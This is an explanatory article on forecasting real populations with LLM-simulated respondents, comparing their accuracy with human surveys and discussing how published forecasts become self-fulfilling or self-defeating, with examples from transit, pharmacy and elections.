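# When AI Forecasts of Population Behavior Change the Behavior They Forecast

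## Simulated populations and forecasts that affect their subject

A simulated respondent is an AI model that answers questions as a particular person or kind of person would. A simulated population is a set of such respondents whose combined answers are used to forecast what a real group will do, such as how many people will buy a product, vote for a candidate or comply with a rule. Companies and political campaigns now pay for these forecasts, mostly because they arrive within hours and cost far less than a survey. As with any forecast about people, the people concerned can learn of it, or someone else can learn of it and treat them differently. This causes some forecasts to come true and others to fail.

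Suppose a city is planning a night bus and wants to know what share of residents will ride it every week. A proper survey would take two months, so the transport office instead asks 5,000 simulated residents, and 30% say yes. After the office publishes the figure, some residents picture a packed bus and keep driving. Others, who had disliked the thought of waiting alone at midnight, now feel safe enough to try it. Six months later, the city finds that 12% of residents ride every week. The simulation may have been bad, but the real residents also decided after reading a figure that did not exist when the simulated residents answered, so the two groups were answering slightly different questions.

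### How a simulated population produces a forecast

Methods for simulating populations start with a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, which learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. The methods differ mainly in how much information the model has about each person it simulates.

The cheapest method uses demographic personas. The transport office writes a line or two describing each simulated resident (age, sex, district, income), adds the question and records the reply. It repeats this for a set of residents that matches the census proportions, then counts the replies. In *Position*, Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue for this kind of research but have doubts about this version of it. Small changes in a prompt's wording can change the answers a lot, and naming a demographic group may push the model toward text written about that group rather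 than by its members, or toward a stereotype.

Interviews supply much more detail. In 2024 the computer scientist Joon Sung Park and colleagues recruited a representative sample of 1,052 US adults. An AI interviewer talked with each of them for about two hours about their life history and values, as CVS Health's *The Flight Simulator for Management* recounts. The researchers then put each transcript into the prompt of an "agent" standing in for that person. To get a group forecast, researchers ask every agent the same question and tally the replies. The agents' answers to survey questions were fairly close to those of the people they represented. The tally can represent the country only because the interviewees were representative of it, so a city that wanted a forecast of its own population would have to interview its own residents.

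Fine-tuning changes the model itself. Developers continue its training on records of what people said or chose, so that its answers become more like human ones. Anthis and colleagues cite Binz and colleagues, who fine-tuned Llama-3.1-70B, a model with downloadable weights, on data from 160 experiments with human subjects. A polling firm could do the same with its old survey answers, but it would still have to tell the model whose answer it wanted.

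In all of these methods each respondent can answer alone, whereas interacting agents talk to one another first. Park's group showed an early version in 2023 with Smallville, a simulated town whose agents kept memories, formed intentions and revised their beliefs. They passed on news and organized group activities that nobody had scripted. The forecast is the state the simulated population reaches after interacting, which can be far from the sum of the agents' first answers. This approach suits the night bus example, since whether one person rides depends partly on whether the neighbors do. It also lets errors spread more easily, because agents treat one another's replies as evidence, including the odd ones.

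Commercial systems mix these methods. CVS Health, the US pharmacy and health company, describes agents that draw on interviews and past choices. It describes survey-style questioning as the first stage and simulations of whole markets as the last.

### Public forecasts and the response function

In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani distinguished private forecasts from public ones, and *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) applies the distinction to machine learning. A private forecast is hidden from everyone who could act on it. If a teacher guesses her pupils' exam marks and seals the list in an envelope, her forecasts are private. They become public if she reads the list aloud, or if she tells no one but uses it to decide who gets extra lessons. The second case is easy to overlook, and it means that many confidential business forecasts count as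 public.

A performative forecast causally affects the outcome it predicts. Publication alone does not make a forecast performative, since people may ignore it. A newspaper's prediction that a street market will be busy on Saturday is performative if it causes more or fewer people to come.

A self-fulfilling forecast moves the outcome toward the prediction. In Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's example, a video site's model predicts that a visitor will like a video, so the site displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. A self-defeating forecast moves the outcome away from the prediction. For example, when a navigation service predicts light traffic on a road, drivers switch to that road and fill it.

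The response function R gives the outcome, R(p), that follows when somebody releases or acts on a forecast p. Suppose an app tells drivers how many minutes a bridge will take to cross. When it shows 10, they crowd onto the bridge and the crossing takes 25, so R(10) = 25. When it shows 40, many go another way and the crossing takes 12, so R(40) = 12. R describes how drivers respond to the number shown, regardless of how it was produced. A forecast comes true after release when R(p) = p. Grunberg and Modigliani, along with Herbert Simon, argued in 1954 that at least one such forecast exists under fairly mild conditions.

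The video site's model makes a separate prediction for each visitor, rather than a single p that everyone sees, and the effects add up across the population. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner count this among the main differences from the older economic problem, in which one central forecast affects the whole economy.

A forecast is self-fulfilling if publishing it moves behavior toward the predicted value and self-defeating if it moves behavior away, so a self-fulfilling forecast can still be wrong. Suppose a city forecasts that 30% of residents will ride the night bus, but only 20% would ride if the forecast were not published. If 26% ride after publication, the forecast was self-fulfilling but four points too high. If 15% ride, it was self-defeating.

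### Telling an effect from an error

The city forecast 30% and found 12%, a gap of 18 points. If 20% would have ridden had the forecast not been published and had a cheap taxi service not opened in the same months, then 10 points of the gap are error, because the simulated residents were too willing to ride. Publishing the forecast might have discouraged another 5%, a performative effect, and the taxi service might have drawn away the remaining 3%. The city observes only the total, but the split matters to the transport office. Error calls for better simulated residents, while the performative effect calls for thought about what to publish and how. The taxi service's effect is not evidence against the forecasting method.

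The parts of the error can also cancel. Suppose publishing the same 30% figure had drawn people in, and ridership had climbed from 20% to exactly 30%. The forecast would look perfect, so the office would trust the simulation next time, perhaps for a decision where no forecast is published, and would then be off by 10 points.

If a forecast is merely wrong, the response function R is flat, so ridership would have been 20% whether the city had announced 10%, 30% or 50%. An outside event raises or lowers the outcome for every possible announcement. The forecast is performative only where R(p) changes with p. Determining this requires comparing the actual outcome with the one a different forecast would have produced.

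In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2011), the sociologist Michael Biggs bases his definition on this comparison. He describes a teacher who expects great things from a pupil and asks what would have happened if she had thought the pupil mediocre. If she would have taught differently and the pupil would have done worse, her belief helped produce the result. If the pupil would have excelled anyway, her belief only reflected the pupil's existing ability. The two cases look alike to her colleagues, which is why Biggs considers self-fulfilling prophecies so hard to identify in practice.

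Biggs adds a second condition, that at least some of those involved must mistake the causal order and think the belief reflected reality. This excludes conventions such as driving on the left in Britain, where drivers keep left because they expect others to and know that this is the reason. Performative prediction requires only that the forecast had an effect. That seems the better choice for simulated populations, since a published figure can change residents' minds even if they understand exactly why it did.

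### Morgenstern and Merton

The worry that forecasts affect their subject is about a century old. In the 1920s the Austrian economist Oskar Morgenstern spent time at Harvard, where the Harvard Economic Service was forecasting business conditions from regular patterns in a set of curves. He came away unconvinced, and his 1928 book, *Wirtschaftsprognose* ("Economic Forecasting"), argued that economic forecasting could not work. *Fortune Tellers* (Friedman, 2014), a history of the early forecasters, distinguishes two objections: that the economy is too complex to show such patterns, and that any widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure".

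Morgenstern illustrated the problem with the chase between Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty. Each man tries to guess what the other will do, knowing that the other is guessing too, and the chain of guesses has no natural end. He thought the problem was worse with more than two people, and an economy has millions. He nevertheless went on to direct the Austrian Institute for Business Cycle Research from 1931 to 1938.

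His argument establishes that a forecaster with a large audience cannot treat that audience as fixed. It is much weaker as a proof that accurate forecasting is impossible, because it assumes that people's reactions make a forecast wrong, when they sometimes make an otherwise wrong forecast correct.

The American sociologist Robert K. Merton named that opposite case and gave the standard account of it in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). He told a parable set in 1932, in which the Last National Bank is sound but a rumor spreads that it is insolvent. Depositors queue to withdraw their savings, the queue alarms other depositors, and the bank fails. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as an initially false belief that prompts behavior that "makes the originally false conception come true". He thought this happens only in human affairs, since predicting the return of Halley's comet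 does not affect its orbit.

Merton cared more about race than about banks. White trade unionists of his day kept Black workers out of their unions, arguing that Black workers broke strikes. Exclusion left many of those workers with few other jobs, so they did take strikers' places, and the unionists pointed to this as proof. As evidence that the exclusion came first, Merton noted that Black strikebreaking had virtually disappeared in industries that had opened their unions to Black workers. Biggs later made explicit this kind of comparison between outcomes under different beliefs, though the industries that opened their unions may have differed from the rest in other ways.

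The unionists did not have to announce their prediction to Black workers, because acting on it was enough to make it come true. Merton noted that a forecaster can then cite the actual course of events as proof of having been right all along, and he called the result a "reign of error". He mentioned self-defeating forecasts only in a footnote, as "suicidal prophecy". Biggs leaves them out for lack of space, while remarking that they have attracted little attention.

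### Who uses simulated populations in 2026

Simile, a Palo Alto startup that Park co-founded, raised the largest recent sum. It took in $200 million in July 2026 at a valuation of $2 billion, less than six months after raising $100 million, according to *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers* (Dina, 2026). Its clients include CVS Health, the consulting firm Deloitte and the finance app Wealthfront, and it says it aims to model all eight billion people on earth. Its website also displays testimonials from executives at Suntory and Banco Itaú, which are evidence that large firms are trying the product but not that its forecasts are right.

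CVS Health has described its own use in the most detail. In February, CVS Health (2026) stated that its simulations rest on 2.9 million responses from more than 400,000 participants. Dina writes of 400,000 "agentic twins", but CVS's figure counts the people who supplied data. The company asked simulated patients why they skip their medication. In the simulations, trust in the pharmacy and confidence that it handles medicines correctly were the strongest influences on whether patients keep taking their medication. Simulated patients who had stopped mentioned confusing instructions and anxiety about when to refill. Before a national launch of pet prescriptions, CVS researchers tested six concepts on simulated customers in three days, where the usual research would have taken two or three months.

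CVS has publicly confirmed that it runs such studies, but the accuracy figures are the companies' own claims. Simile gives its accuracy as 85–99%. CVS reports agreement of "up to 95%" with its own earlier findings, which is a maximum, not an average, and a CVS executive put the range at 85–95% in IT Brew's *How CVS Health is dabbling in digital twin technology* (2026). CVS also has a financial interest in Simile, since its venture arm joined the July funding round, according to a Chinese financial news item, 中财网's *AI公司Simile五个月估值达20亿美元* (2026). To its credit, the company also says that simulations do not replace research with real people and that live studies should decide high-stakes questions.

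Even if the 95% figure is accurate, agreement with past studies shows only that simulated patients resemble real ones before anybody has acted on the simulation. Once CVS rewrites its refill reminders because simulated patients found them confusing, real patients get different reminders, so the forecast can affect them even if they never see it.

Political use is less well documented. *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (Axios, April 2026) reports that Republican strategists use a product called Aaru to poll simulated voters and test advertisements on them. They also load polls and news stories into another product, MiroFish, and ask how an event such as the end of the Iran war might affect what voters do. The article is evidence that operatives use these tools, but the praise for them comes from unnamed users, and Axios does not say which races the tools were used in.

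Researchers are also trying to work out when a party should use such tools. Karpas (2026), in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, interviewed Claudio Novelli of Yale's Digital Ethics Lab, whose team wrote rules for simulated focus groups. The team advises against using them to learn how voters make sense of politics. It considers testing a message acceptable in some cases, if the stakes are low and the simulation is close enough to real voters, but says a party should not use a simulation to decide on an alliance. One of Novelli's reasons is that language models imitate average people well but unusual people badly, and in politics unusual people often sway the rest.

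Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies campaigns at Syracuse University, told Karpas about a different concern. Political leaders help set what the public thinks about. If they use an AI model to learn what "the public" wants and then repeat it to the public, an artificial opinion may become a real one. Suppose a candidate's simulated voters rank housing first in the spring, and the candidate talks about housing all summer. By October, real voters may rank it first too. An October poll would then match the simulation, but the campaign could not tell from that poll whether the simulation had been right in the spring.

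## How closely simulated respondents match real people

To check whether its simulated voters were right about housing, the campaign would have had to ask real voters that same spring, before the candidate started talking about it. Researchers have run many such comparisons, which measure the error that exists before anyone acts on a forecast.

"Accurate" can mean three things, though. The transport office in the night bus example wants to know what share of residents would say today that they will ride (matching today's answers). It may also want to know how many more would ride at half the fare (predicting the effect of an intervention). And after publishing its 30% forecast, it needs to know how many will ride once residents have read the figure (predicting behavior in a situation the forecast created). Most of the evidence is about matching today's answers.

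### Matching today's answers

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the broadest tests. The team, at Columbia University, worked with people who had already answered more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning and economic preferences. It used each person's answers to make a digital twin, a simulated respondent that stands in for that person. It then asked the people and their twins the same questions in 19 new studies, such as whether they would share a certain article or apply for a certain job. The team had registered all 164 outcomes in advance, so it could not drop unfavorable ones unnoticed.

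On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the twins scored 0.748, compared with 0.629 for random answers and 0.734 for a model given no information about the person. A model given 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, which is statistically indistinguishable from the full twin. People had spent almost two and a half hours answering the original questions, but on this measure their answers barely improved the match.

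Simulated twins captured differences between people somewhat better than simulations given only demographics. The correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers averaged 0.20, compared with 0.145 for demographics alone. Peng and colleagues liken the 0.20 correlation to the one between height and intelligence.

A city needs to know how many residents will ride, not which ones, so errors about individuals matter only if they don't cancel out. The twins' errors did not cancel out, and their average answer missed the human average by 0.35 standard deviations, which Peng and colleagues calculate is about the error from surveying ten people. Adding twins does not fix this, because averaging removes errors that vary between respondents but not errors they share. When Morris, Leff and Enns went from 500 simulated respondents to 5,000 in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*,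 the error fell only from 6.8 points to 6.7. The transport office's 5,000 simulated residents are therefore far less informative than 5,000 survey replies.

The main Columbia results come from GPT-4.1, a now-old model from April 2025. The team got no better results with GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro, and worse results with the model that Binz and colleagues had fine-tuned on psychology experiments.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, report more encouraging numbers for their interview-based agents. In a later revision, they ran the agents on Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model, and scored them on 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. An agent never saw the real person's answer to the question it was predicting.

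| Method | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| Sample's most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Agent with demographics only | 60.4% |
| Agent with the interview | 69.4% |
| Agent with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Smaller model, fine-tuned on the same material and on other people's answers to the target questions | 75.2% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

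People match their own earlier answers only 79.5% of the time after two weeks, so that is a fairer target than 100%. Predictions from demographics were barely more accurate than giving everyone the most common answer. Predictions from interview and survey answers together closed about two thirds of the gap between that baseline and people's own consistency. An ordinary statistical method with no language model was almost as accurate (72.6%), but it had to learn from other people's answers to the question it was predicting. A forecaster with a new question has no such answers, which is a point in favor of simulation.

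The table also helps interpret companies' accuracy claims, such as Simile's 85–99%. An earlier version of Park's paper reported 85%, which was the agents' accuracy divided by people's own consistency. Giving everybody the most common answer would score 75% on that scale.

The newer model may partly explain why Park's agents did so much better than Columbia's twins, but the difference in questions probably matters more. Attitudes to religion or government tend to go together, so knowing some of a person's opinions helps a lot in predicting the others. The Columbia studies, by contrast, deliberately included material that nobody had published. A question about a night bus that does not exist yet is more like the Columbia questions.

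Simulated opinion polls are also more accurate on familiar questions than on unfamiliar ones. Morris and colleagues' simulation came within about 2 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump and on which party people would vote for in Congress, but it was off by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Language models are trained on text that includes many poll results, so their accuracy on frequently polled questions may come from memorized results. To rule that out, researchers need to compare a model's answers with outcomes that did not exist when it gave them.

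Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* reports a test of simulated voters in the November 2026 elections. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it had a commercial interest in the answer being no. Its researchers created 1,000 simulated voters for each of 14 states, matched to the 2024 results and current party identification, and used OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol to estimate how each would vote. They froze the forecasts five weeks before the election and later compared them with the preliminary returns and with polling averages from the day they were frozen.

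The simulation missed the margin between the two parties by 8.3 points, and the polling averages missed it by 6.4. (Both figures are root-mean-square errors, which give large misses extra weight.) On average, the simulation leaned 5.7 points too Republican and the polls 3.8. Subtracting these leans leaves errors of about 6.0 and 5.1 points, so much of the simulation's disadvantage came from its stronger Republican lean. The simulation picked the winner in 9 of the 14 races, and the polls did in 10. With so few races, the polls' advantage is not decisive, and another company's simulation might have done better. But election returns are public, so Verasight's interest in the result is less of a worry here than it would be with a private benchmark.

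In a separate test in September 2026, the Pew Research Center, a nonprofit that runs its own polls, compared digital twins with the results of high-quality opinion polls. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that the twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults.

A European study had more favorable results. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, Imam (2026) fine-tuned a language model on published survey results from about 40 countries. The model receives the national result for a question and predicts how a particular group, such as women over 60, differs from it. On 278 held-out questions, 4.5% of a group's predicted answers would have had to move to another option to match the real result. The figure was 5.1% for a statistical model of demographic differences and 5.6% for the assumption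 that every group answers like the whole country.

This is a 12% improvement on a sensible rival, but the task was to break down a national figure that had already been measured. The fine-tuned model also lost its lead on surveys conducted after the release of its underlying language model, whose answers could not have been in the training data. It still beat the statistical model (4.6% error against 5.0%), but simply assuming that each group's gap from the national figure had not changed since it was last published did better than both (4.1%). That method was possible because most of the questions had appeared in earlier surveys, which would not be the case for questions about a new bus line. Imam founded the company that sells the model.

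### Too little variation and misplaced group differences

Simulated respondents' answers vary less than real people's. In the Columbia study, the twins' answers varied less than the humans' on 154 of the 164 outcomes. *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2024) had already reported the problem in ChatGPT. When Park and colleagues gave their agents only demographics, the standard deviation of the agents' answers was 70% of that of real people's answers. Interviews and survey answers raised this to 87%.

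Simulations also often make the differences between groups too large. Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, found that Pew's simulated respondents exaggerated the gaps between demographic groups and gave some answers almost unanimously. The average correlation between attitudes and political ideology was 0.26 among Park's participants, 0.57 among agents given only demographics, and 0.38 among agents given the richer material.

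These two errors can easily have the same cause. If a model always answers as a typical young renter or a typical retired farmer would, answers within each group become more alike and the difference between the groups grows.

In Verasight's Senate test, by contrast, simulated voters mostly got the direction of group differences right but made them too small. One possible reason is that Verasight took probabilities from the model instead of single answers. If 60% of a group favors a candidate, a model that always gives the most likely answer turns this into 100%, while a model that gives a probability can leave it at 60% or move it closer to 50%. Nobody has tested whether this explains the difference, so a forecaster cannot yet assume that a simulation will overstate group differences or that it will understate them.

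Accurate national totals can hide large errors for subgroups. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* describes an early test in which the overall figures on familiar political questions came within four points of the real ones, while the errors for subgroups averaged 10 points and reached 30 for the smallest. A city that checked only the total would miss these errors, and might then use the same simulation to decide which districts get bus service.

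Some errors consistently lean one way, which matters for particular clients. The Columbia twins' answers showed more trust in other people, less concern about targeted advertising, and more willingness to let an algorithm decide who gets hired than the answers of the people they simulated. A company that asks simulated customers whether they would accept an automated service should probably expect the answers to overstate acceptance. The twins were also more accurate for political moderates and for people with more education and income. In Park's newer agents, with the full material, the accuracy gaps by education and income were no larger than the gaps in how consistently people themselves answered, so the bias by education and income may be fading.

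### Predicting the effect of an intervention

Suppose two simulations both match a survey in which 20% of residents say they would ride at the current fare. One predicts that halving the fare would raise that share by 2 percentage points, and the other predicts 15. The city can't use a survey of current opinion to decide which prediction to believe, because it measures responses to the current fare but not to the lower one.

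Language models do surprisingly well at predicting the results of experiments. The psychologist Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues gathered 70 US experiments with almost 120,000 participants. They gave GPT-4 descriptions of hypothetical participants, along with the messages and questions from each experiment, and had it estimate the responses. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, reports that the estimates correlated strongly with the real results and that the model was often good at ranking treatments by how well they worked. Combining the model's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone, which suggests that each captures something the other misses.

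The estimated effects were about twice as large as the real ones, but the inflation varies too much for a forecaster to correct it by halving the results. Park and colleagues ran five published experiments on both their participants and their agents. The agents given only demographics overstated the effects by a median factor of 8.2, and those given interviews and surveys by 4.9. The simulations again ranked the effects well, with a correlation of 0.92 between simulated and real effects, although five experiments are very few for computing a correlation.

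A model can also predict a result correctly because its training data described the experiment. Peng and colleagues tested the default effect, people's tendency to stick with whichever option is already selected. The twins showed the effect strongly in a classic version but not at all in a new one. Testing only the classic version would have suggested that the twins reproduce the effect in general.

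What people do may be harder to predict than what they say. Park's participants also played economic games for real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. The interviews and surveys did not help predict their choices, and none of the prompted agents did meaningfully better than assuming that everyone would make the average choice. The agents' choices were too close to the one that earns the most money. This is a concern for forecasts of purchases or bus rides, which also involve money.

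A model's forecast can depend heavily on the conventional estimate it starts from, as in Imam's model of how riders would respond to a months-long metro closure. Starting from a standard transport formula, the model predicted that 11.8% of affected riders would change their behavior, close to the formula's 9.3%. Without the formula, it predicted 45%, and its answers hardly changed with the length of the delay, which makes that version unsuitable for planning. The closure has not happened yet, so nobody knows the true figure.

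In *Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents*, Shirani and Bayati (2025) tried but failed to reproduce an experiment on 61 million Facebook users, in which a message showing which friends had voted raised turnout slightly. They put 20,000 agents with census demographics into a network taken from Twitter. The agents read posts, liked them, replied, and reported how likely they were to vote. Some saw a plain appeal to vote, and others also saw how many users planned to vote and the names of some they followed who planned to.

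In the simulation, as on Facebook, the message about other people worked better than the plain appeal. But the simulation overestimated the message's direct effect on turnout, at 3.9 percentage points against 0.39 in the real experiment, and underestimated how much its influence spread from person to person. On Facebook, influence through friends produced about 4.7 extra votes for every vote the message won directly, compared with 0.4 in the simulation. A campaign relying on the simulation would pay to reach every voter directly, even though most of the gain on Facebook came through friends.

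Shirani and Bayati offer three reasons for the gap. Their agents saw the message over 30 days rather than only on election day, had no jobs or children to distract them, and never met face to face. The longer exposure must account for some of the gap. It probably does not account for all of it, since the message had already raised the agents' stated voting intentions by about 1.5 points in the early rounds, though intentions are not the same as turnout.

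### Predicting behavior after the forecast is out

Matching survey results is weak evidence that a simulation can predict how people react to a forecast. A simulation can reproduce today's 20% exactly and still predict the wrong direction of response to a published forecast of 30%. Accuracy in predicting the effects of interventions is more relevant, since publishing a forecast is itself an intervention. Publishing a forecast is unusual among interventions, though, because each resident responds to a claim about what the other residents will do, and their responses then change how full the bus is.

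None of these studies showed people a simulated forecast of their own behavior and then checked whether the simulation had predicted their reaction. The turnout simulation comes closest, because a count of people who plan to vote is much like a published forecast. In that simulation, the direct response was ten times too large. Imam's metro forecast does not recalculate crowding and travel times after riders change their plans, so it cannot show how those changes would lead other riders to change theirs. The transport office could tell its simulated residents about the 30% and ask them again, but nobody has measured how well simulated residents predict real people's reactions to a forecast.

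*AI Behavioral Science*, a 2026 research agenda by a large group of social scientists, recommends that researchers check the variance and extremes of simulated answers as well as the averages, and that they have less confidence in simulations the more a setting differs from those already tested. The known errors give some idea of what could go wrong in simulating people's reactions, but what follows is inference, since these studies did not measure it.

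If simulated residents vary less than real ones, the simulation can mispredict how people react to a published forecast. Suppose each resident will ride only if the published figure is above some personal minimum, because a fuller bus feels safer at midnight. The minimums follow a bell curve with an average of 35% and a standard deviation of 20 points. If the city publishes 30%, then 40% of residents ride, and if it publishes 40%, then 60% do. If the simulated residents have the same average but only 70% of the spread, as in Park's agents with demographics alone, the same change in the published figure moves ridership from 36% to 64%, so the simulation overstates the reaction. It understates ridership when the published figure is low. If the city publishes 10%, about 11% of real residents still ride, but only 4% of simulated ones do, because the simulation is missing most of the people who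 do not mind an empty bus.

A simulation that exaggerates group differences could predict the citywide total correctly and still be wrong about individual districts. Suppose publishing the forecast raises ridership by 4 percentage points among residents under 40 and lowers it by 4 points among older residents, while the simulation puts both effects at 10 points. In a city with equal numbers of each group, the effects cancel in both reality and the simulation, so the error doesn't show in the citywide forecast. In a student district where 80% of residents are under 40, ridership would rise by 2.4 points, but the simulation would predict 6. If the office scheduled extra buses there based on that prediction, some would run nearly empty.

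## When people see a forecast of their own behavior

Researchers know a fair amount about how people react to forecasts of their own behavior. Most of the evidence comes from elections, where polls and forecasts reach the voters who decide the result.

### From a published number to a changed total

A published forecast changes behavior in several steps. A resident has to see the forecast that 30% will ride the night bus, believe it to some degree, revise her estimate of how full the bus will be, and choose differently as a result. The total changes only if enough residents change their choices in the same direction.

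The effects of these steps multiply, so even a forecast with a large audience can have a small effect. Suppose 20% of residents would ride the bus without a forecast, and residents expect about that share. The city publishes a forecast of 30%, and half of the residents see it. They trust it only partly, so they raise their expectation by 5 points instead of 10. For each point their expectation rises, another 0.4% of them ride. Ridership then rises by 2 points among those who saw the forecast and by 1 point across the city, so the forecast is self-fulfilling but closes only a tenth of the gap between 20% and 30%.

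Forecasts often fail to change behavior because people never see them. *Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2020) reviews field experiments in which researchers told voters that an election was close. Poll results showing a closer race raised turnout among people reached by telephone. Postcards had no detectable effect, and the researchers could not check whether anyone had read them.

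A hoax in August 2026 illustrates how a poll's effect can depend on who repeats it. *What to know about the fake election poll numbers* (Peoples, Thomson-Deveaux and Sweet, 2026) reports that an unknown firm called Median Strategies posted invented polls for races in Wisconsin, Nevada and Los Angeles. The Wisconsin and Nevada polls drew little reaction, and prices for those races did not noticeably move on Kalshi, a market where people bet on events. But the campaign of Los Angeles mayor Karen Bass shared the poll that put her about 12 points ahead, and a newspaper covered it. The price of a Kalshi contract that pays a dollar if Bass wins rose from about 63 cents to 65. Few people were trading, so the price is weak evidence of how many believed the poll.

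People who see a forecast may believe only part of it or may misunderstand it. Westwood and colleagues showed 4,151 Americans a projection for an imaginary Senate race. Some read the share of the vote that the candidate they agreed with would get, some read that candidate's chance of winning, and some read both. Given the polling error the researchers assumed, 55% of the vote corresponds to an 87% chance of winning, so the two figures carried the same information. People who read "87%" put the chance at only 70% on average, but they expected the candidate to get 64.6% of the vote, whereas people who read "55%" expected 56.5%. About 9% of those who saw only a chance of winning gave nearly the same number when estimating the vote share, so they had probably confused the two.

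Full belief may still change nothing. A resident who is asleep by ten has no use for a night bus, however full it is.

### Which way people move

Suppose a resident rides the bus if v + b × e is greater than zero, where v is the bus's value to her if nobody else rides, e is the share of residents she expects to ride, and b is how much each extra point of expected ridership changes that value. If a fuller bus feels safer to her, b is positive, and a forecast that raises e makes her more likely to ride. If she hates standing, b is negative, and the same forecast makes her less likely to ride. The response function R slopes upward if most nearly undecided residents have a positive b, and downward if most have a negative one.

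A messaging app has a clearly positive b because it is useless without other users, while a road at rush hour has a clearly negative one. People may also follow a crowd because they take its choice as evidence of quality. *Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions*, a 2025 study, gives the example of a restaurant in an unfamiliar city, where a line of waiting customers suggests that the food is good. A diner may join the line even though she would prefer an empty restaurant.

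A forecast tends to fulfil itself if the choice becomes more attractive as more people make it, and to defeat itself if the choice becomes less attractive. The opposite can happen because people react to the difference between the forecast and what they already expected. Suppose residents prefer a fuller bus and expect 40% of people to ride, but only 20% would ride without a forecast. The city then forecasts 30%, which is above 20% but below what residents expected. They now expect an emptier bus, so some of them stop riding and ridership falls to 18%, further from the forecast. If residents had disliked crowds, the same forecast would have raised ridership toward 30%.

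So the transport office needs to know what residents expect their neighbors to do to predict which way its forecast will shift behavior, but it asked its simulated residents only what they would do themselves.

### False popularity in a music market

In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), the sociologists Matthew Salganik and Duncan Watts tested a case where popularity makes a choice more attractive. They built a website where 12,207 participants could listen to songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Once the site had real download counts, they reversed them for some later visitors, so that the most popular song showed the count of the least popular, the second most popular showed the count of the second least popular, and so on. New downloads then added to the false counts.

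For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But the very best songs recovered, so the ranking did not end up fully inverted. Visitors also downloaded fewer songs overall, perhaps because many tried the songs at the top and did not like them much.

The sociologist Arnout van de Rijt describes how such a recovery can work in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*. Many people pick whatever is most popular, but a substantial number pick what they think is best. Their choices make the better option more popular, which gives later people a reason to pick it too, and it may eventually take the lead.

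This kind of correction requires people to choose repeatedly and see updated counts. Night bus riders can see how full the bus is on each trip, so an inflated forecast should lose its influence after a few weeks. Elections don't allow this correction, because voters choose once and see the count only afterward. On the other hand, someone who downloads a free song loses very little if it turns out to be bad. People probably follow a ranking less readily when a mistake would have worse consequences.

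### Support for the leader

Political scientists call a shift of votes toward the leading candidate a bandwagon effect and a shift toward the trailing one an underdog effect. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that Herbert Simon was considering these two effects when he argued in 1954 that a published election forecast can still come true even if voters react to it.

Recent experiments mostly find bandwagon effects. *How are Voters Influenced by Opinion Polls?* (2016) found that people in Denmark who learned that a party was gaining in the polls became more likely to vote for it, whether the party was large or small. It also found some evidence that news of a decline reduced a party's vote, and no evidence of an underdog effect. Dahlgaard and colleagues' *How election polls shape voting behaviour* also lists bandwagon findings from the Netherlands, France, Austria and Germany.

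In survey experiments of this kind, every participant sees the poll and answers a question about voting soon after. In a campaign, the same poll would compete with months of other news.

Evidence from actual ballots suggests that the effect also occurs outside surveys. Vincent Pons and Clémence Tricaud studied 22,557 French parliamentary and local elections to see how candidates fare after narrowly finishing ahead of or behind a rival. Such candidates have almost equal support, so if the one ranked higher then does much better, the ranking itself is the likely cause. The UCLA Anderson Review reports that even candidates who finished a very close second found the disadvantage hard to overcome, and that the effect is as strong now as it was 60 years ago.

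Some of those French voters wanted to back a winner, while others were voting strategically. A voter who would accept either of two candidates may choose the one ranked higher to avoid wasting her vote. Even if she doesn't care about being on the winning side, her choice also becomes more attractive as others make it, so under the rule the effect is in the same direction.

A small average effect can hide a lot of movement. *Why Do People Underestimate Polling Effects?* points out that bandwagon and underdog effects offset each other in the total. If a poll moves 4% of voters toward the leader and 3% toward the trailing candidate, the candidates' shares change by only 1 point, although 7% of voters changed their minds. The Danish result therefore means that underdog voters did not outnumber bandwagon voters, though there may still have been some.

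One point can be enough. Since 2000, a margin of less than 2.5 points has decided more than a quarter of parliamentary elections in the European Union, according to The Loop's *How powerful are polls in influencing election outcomes?*

### Turnout when the result looks certain

In a standard political science formula from William Riker and Peter Ordeshook, a person votes if P × B + D is greater than C. P is her perceived chance of casting the deciding vote, B is what she gains if her side wins, D is her sense of duty, and C is the time and trouble voting takes. A forecast that one side will almost certainly win lowers P for people on both sides, which makes voting look less worthwhile.

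Westwood and colleagues tested this with a game played for real money. In each of five rounds, 1,171 people joined one of two teams and could pay $1 to vote for it. They gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it lost. Before deciding, they saw their team's projected vote share and its probability of winning, supposedly calculated from a poll of the players. Both numbers were random, so any difference in voting came from the forecast, not the state of the race.

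The further the probability was from 50%, the fewer people voted. Voting fell by 3.4 percentage points when the probability was 20 points from 50%, and by 6.9 points when it was 40 points away. The projected vote share had no detectable effect, but it varied only between 40% and 60%, so the study could have missed a small effect.

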